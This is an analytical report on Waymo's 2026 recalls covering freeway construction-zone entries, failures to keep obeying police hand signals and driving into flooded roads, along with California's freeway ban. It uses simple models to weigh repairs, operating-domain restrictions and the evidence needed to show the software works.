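The recall report gives two reasons why a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the zone. The report joins these reasons with "and/or", so it does not identify the cause of each entry.

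A simplified example shows how either fault can send a car between the cones. Suppose traffic is merging from the right, and the planner gives a penalty *H* to staying among the merging cars. The coned-off lane on the left is empty. Let *p* be the software's estimate of the chance that this lane is closed, and *K* the penalty for entering a lane that is certainly closed. The car enters the lane if

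*pK* < *H*.

With *H* = 2 and *K* = 10, the car enters whenever *p* is below 0.2. Engineers can make this less likely by improving recognition, which raises *p*, or by giving closures more priority, which raises *K*. If they raise *K* to 50, the car enters only when *p* is below 0.04. But if the software hardly recognises an unusual closure and estimates *p* at only 0.02, the car still drives in.

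Waymo does not disclose whether its planner compares penalties in this way. Whatever method it uses, giving closures more priority helps only if the software identifies a lane as at least possibly closed.

### What the first repair covered

Waymo's update addressed both faults. It made cars better at recognizing freeway construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. According to the report, the update also improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote assistance do more if a car entered one.

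Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June. According to the recall report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but news reports put the return in late July. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July for Phoenix, the first city. Both dates may be right if Waymo drove without public passengers for the first month, as it does when it opens a new city.

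The table shows how a later closure could fall outside each part of the repair. The last column is inferred from the filing's wording, because Waymo has not explained the later failures in this much detail.

| Part of the repair | What it depends on | What might fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | The closure resembles those used to develop the update | Widely spaced or fallen cones, a missing sign, an unusual merge |
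| More priority for construction zones | The software recognises the zone in time | A closure that comes into view late, behind a lorry or around a bend |
| Lower speed in a possible zone | The software suspects that it is in a zone | A zone that the software takes for an ordinary lane |
| Better response to emergency vehicles | The software suspects that it is in a zone | Police slowing traffic on an open freeway |
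| Earlier identification of planned closures | The road agency's information is complete and current | A lane closed after a crash, or a crew that starts early |

Cone spacing may matter particularly on fast roads. If cones stand 20 metres apart, each gap is several car lengths long, and a planner that searches for free space may find a path through it. A person sees a line of cones as a barrier even though most of the line is empty road. A policy has to learn this from examples or get it from a rule, and it must still treat the line as a barrier when one cone is missing.

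### New entries in October and November

Citing the November recall documents, Rivers reports that Waymo cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three cars that entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, the kind of rolling roadblock that Hogan described.

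News reports disagree on when these two incidents happened. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November and the traffic break to 6 November, as does WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), citing NBC News. However, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places both incidents in the previous week, which began on 9 November. The recall documents list three entries for 9 November, which matches the number of cars at Burlingame. That favours the later date, but the Burlingame cars could be among the earlier eight. Either way, the last listed entries came two days before the DMV's order of 11 November.

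The June repair may not have covered situations like the traffic break. According to Freedom Bunker, officers were holding traffic back so that debris could be cleared from the road. A video shows the Waymo car speeding past stopped vehicles and trying to get around the patrol cars, and several officers had to block its path before it stayed back. Rivers adds that it briefly drove on the shoulder. A traffic break does not require cones or construction signs, so the software may not have treated the road as a construction zone, and the improved response to emergency vehicles may not have applied.

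The incident counts alone don't show whether the June repair helped. The first recall report lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November documents list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo's freeway service had grown in the meantime, adding Miami in May and Austin in September. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo also expanded its California service area in August. If the fleet drove twice as many freeway miles per day in the autumn, the number of incidents per mile would have fallen by about 60%. The April restriction also makes the periods harder to compare, because it probably reduced freeway driving for part of the spring.

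Counting cars may also exaggerate how many different closures the software failed to handle. If all seven cars on 18 May met the same closure, they revealed the same weakness, which is closer to one failed test of the software than to seven, even though the road crew still faced seven cars.

The recall documents, as Rivers relays them, list no entries before October, which is also odd. At the rate seen in October and early November, we would expect about 18 entries in the 64 days from 29 July. The smaller service in August may explain part of the difference. A later software release could have made the behaviour worse, or the documents may not cover the earlier months. In any case, the lack of listed entries in the first two months after the return was a poor guide to the next six weeks.

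### California's order and Waymo's reply

The DMV's order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway, but lets its cars keep carrying passengers on other streets. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show that its vehicles can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. The order has no end date. Freedom Bunker reports that rules adopted on 28 April allow the DMV to impose such targeted restrictions, so it did not have to suspend the whole service.

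When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets. California could not require this in other states, but the cars in Arizona, Florida and Texas might have the same fault. Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries involved no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also points to its low overall crash rates. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per million miles.

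Overall crash rates are weak evidence about this fault, partly because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. A car may also drive through many closed lanes without hitting anyone because the workers happen to be further along or behind a lorry. Even if the 11 autumn entries were independent and none led to a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a collision per entry would be 24%.

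The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May entries. Road workers rely on lane closures to keep traffic away from them, and a person hit at freeway speed is unlikely to survive. The DMV therefore had good reason to act before anyone died, even if Waymo's average crash rate was low. Its case was stronger because Waymo had already returned to freeways once, relying on a repair that failed.

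Koopman welcomed the ban, telling *The New York Times* that it was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before," according to WFTV. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the television station KGO that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context. These views are compatible, because a system can be safer on average and still be unfit for a particular kind of road.

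The ban inconveniences passengers and also creates safety risks, because some will take longer trips on streets with more junctions and pedestrians, and others will ride on the freeway with a human driver. A full comparison would have to include those risks. But passengers accept the risk of a trip to get somewhere, while road workers gain nothing from having a driverless car in their lane.

### A second recall for police hand signals

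Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The closed-lane recall, 26E086, appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles and both generations of hardware, while the June recall covered only the fifth generation. Waymo was still working on the software remedy, so it was relying on the halt to freeway driving in the meantime.

The other recall, 26E087, concerns cars that do not stay stopped for police hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the junction seemed clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

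The car had therefore recognised the signal and obeyed it at first, but apparently nothing made it keep obeying once the officer was out of view. A policy that acts only on current sensor readings cannot solve this problem, because the right action depends on what happened a few seconds earlier, and a junction with a hidden officer may look exactly like one with no officer.

Suppose the software keeps obeying an officer's signal to stop for three seconds after it last detects the officer. If a bus blocks the view for five seconds, the car will go too early. Extending the limit to a minute would prevent that, but the car might then sit at the junction long after the officer had left. A better rule would depend on why the officer disappeared from view, because an officer hidden by a bus is probably still directing traffic, and one who has walked back to a patrol car probably is not. Waymo has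 not explained how its update decides how long to keep obeying an officer's signal.

The school bus defect also involved cars that stopped correctly and then set off too soon, though Waymo traced it to a conflict between two rules.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began installing the hand-signal update in mid-September, four months after the crash. The Straits Times gives 6 November as the completion date. Neither report mentions an independent test, and a few weeks without a reported crash would prove little because the sequence of events was so unusual. An outside laboratory could test the update on a closed course by having an actor direct traffic and a lorry hide the actor for two, five or twenty seconds. It should run the old and new software through the same tests, including some in which the actor really leaves, so that a car can't pass by staying stopped indefinitely.

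### A flooded road in San Antonio

The flood recall is the clearest example of a car that detected a hazard but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather. The defect is that the cars may slow down for such water on faster roads without stopping.

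A correct response requires both recognition and the right decision. If *d* is the chance of detecting a dangerous flood, and *a* the chance of acting correctly after detecting it, then

chance of a correct response = *d* × *a*.

If the software detects deep water with probability *d* = 0.9 and responds correctly to the water it detects with probability *a* = 0.5, the car responds correctly 45% of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to 50%, while raising *a* to 0.9 would raise it to 81%. More pictures of flooded roads may help little if the software already detects the water. The software needs examples, a reward or a rule that connects deep water with stopping.

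Imitation could easily teach a driving policy to slow down for deep water when it should stop. Most standing water on roads is shallow, and drivers usually slow down and go through it, so slowing is the right response in nearly all the recordings. Deep floods are rare and careful drivers avoid them, so few recordings show a driver deciding to stop. This may explain the behaviour, but Waymo's report gives no cause, and an engineer could have coded the response by hand.

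The speed of the road may also have affected the decision. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping in the lane, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep is above 2%. On a faster road, stopping is more dangerous because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. If that made stopping five times as bad, the threshold would rise to 10%. A car that estimated the chance at 5% would then stop on the slower road but keep driving on the faster one. This could explain why the recall was limited to faster roads, but there are other possible explanations.

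Cameras show the surface of the water but not its depth, which makes *q* hard to estimate. A detailed map that records the road's height could help. If the map gives the road's height as 2.0 metres at the water's edge and 1.4 metres at the lowest point of the dip, the water there is about 60 centimetres deep, unless the flood has washed away part of the road.

### The flood remedy and its limits

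On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude from its operating domain more of the conditions in which its cars were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. All 3,791 recalled vehicles had the interim remedy that day.

The problem continued after the April restrictions. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The cars may have met floods that the weather controls did not account for, or flooded streets that were too slow for those restrictions to apply. These explanations would call for different changes, but the report does not establish which is correct.

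The permanent repair was still in development when Waymo submitted its report on 6 May. On 11 May, NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Neither document gives a date for finishing the repair. Until Waymo supplies the repair and shows that it works, the flood recall depends on keeping the cars away from water, and a car that comes upon a flood unexpectedly may still drive in.

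### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Narrowing the operating domain works at once, which is a great advantage over new software. Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the entries of 18 May, began installing its freeway repair after 29 days, and finished after 42. Engineers also don't need to find the cause before restricting driving, and a restriction is much less likely than a change to the driving policy to introduce a new fault elsewhere.

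Excluding a situation protects people better when the company can identify it in advance. A freeway is easy to exclude because maps show where it is, but a flood may form in twenty minutes at one underpass while the rest of the city stays dry. A stricter weather rule would keep cars out of more floods but also cancel more rides on days when no street floods. Waymo could have excluded construction zones instead of whole freeways if it had known where all the zones were, but unplanned closures make that impossible.

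A company that imposes such a restriction also concedes that the policy's behaviour has not transferred to the excluded situation. The restriction is acceptable as a temporary measure, but a low crash rate then covers an easier task than before. Waymo also loses business because, as Koopman points out, robotaxis need freeways to serve airports well. The company therefore has a strong reason to return to freeways as soon as it can.

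While the cars stay away, a lack of new incidents can't show whether a repair works. Waymo's supervised freeway tests can provide evidence if the company counts the times a specialist had to take over at a closure. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the cars would have to handle about 300 closures in a row correctly to show with 95% confidence that the software fails at fewer than 1% of them. These should be different closures in several cities, by day and night, including some that aren't on any list of planned works, because 300 passes through the same cones would test only one layout.
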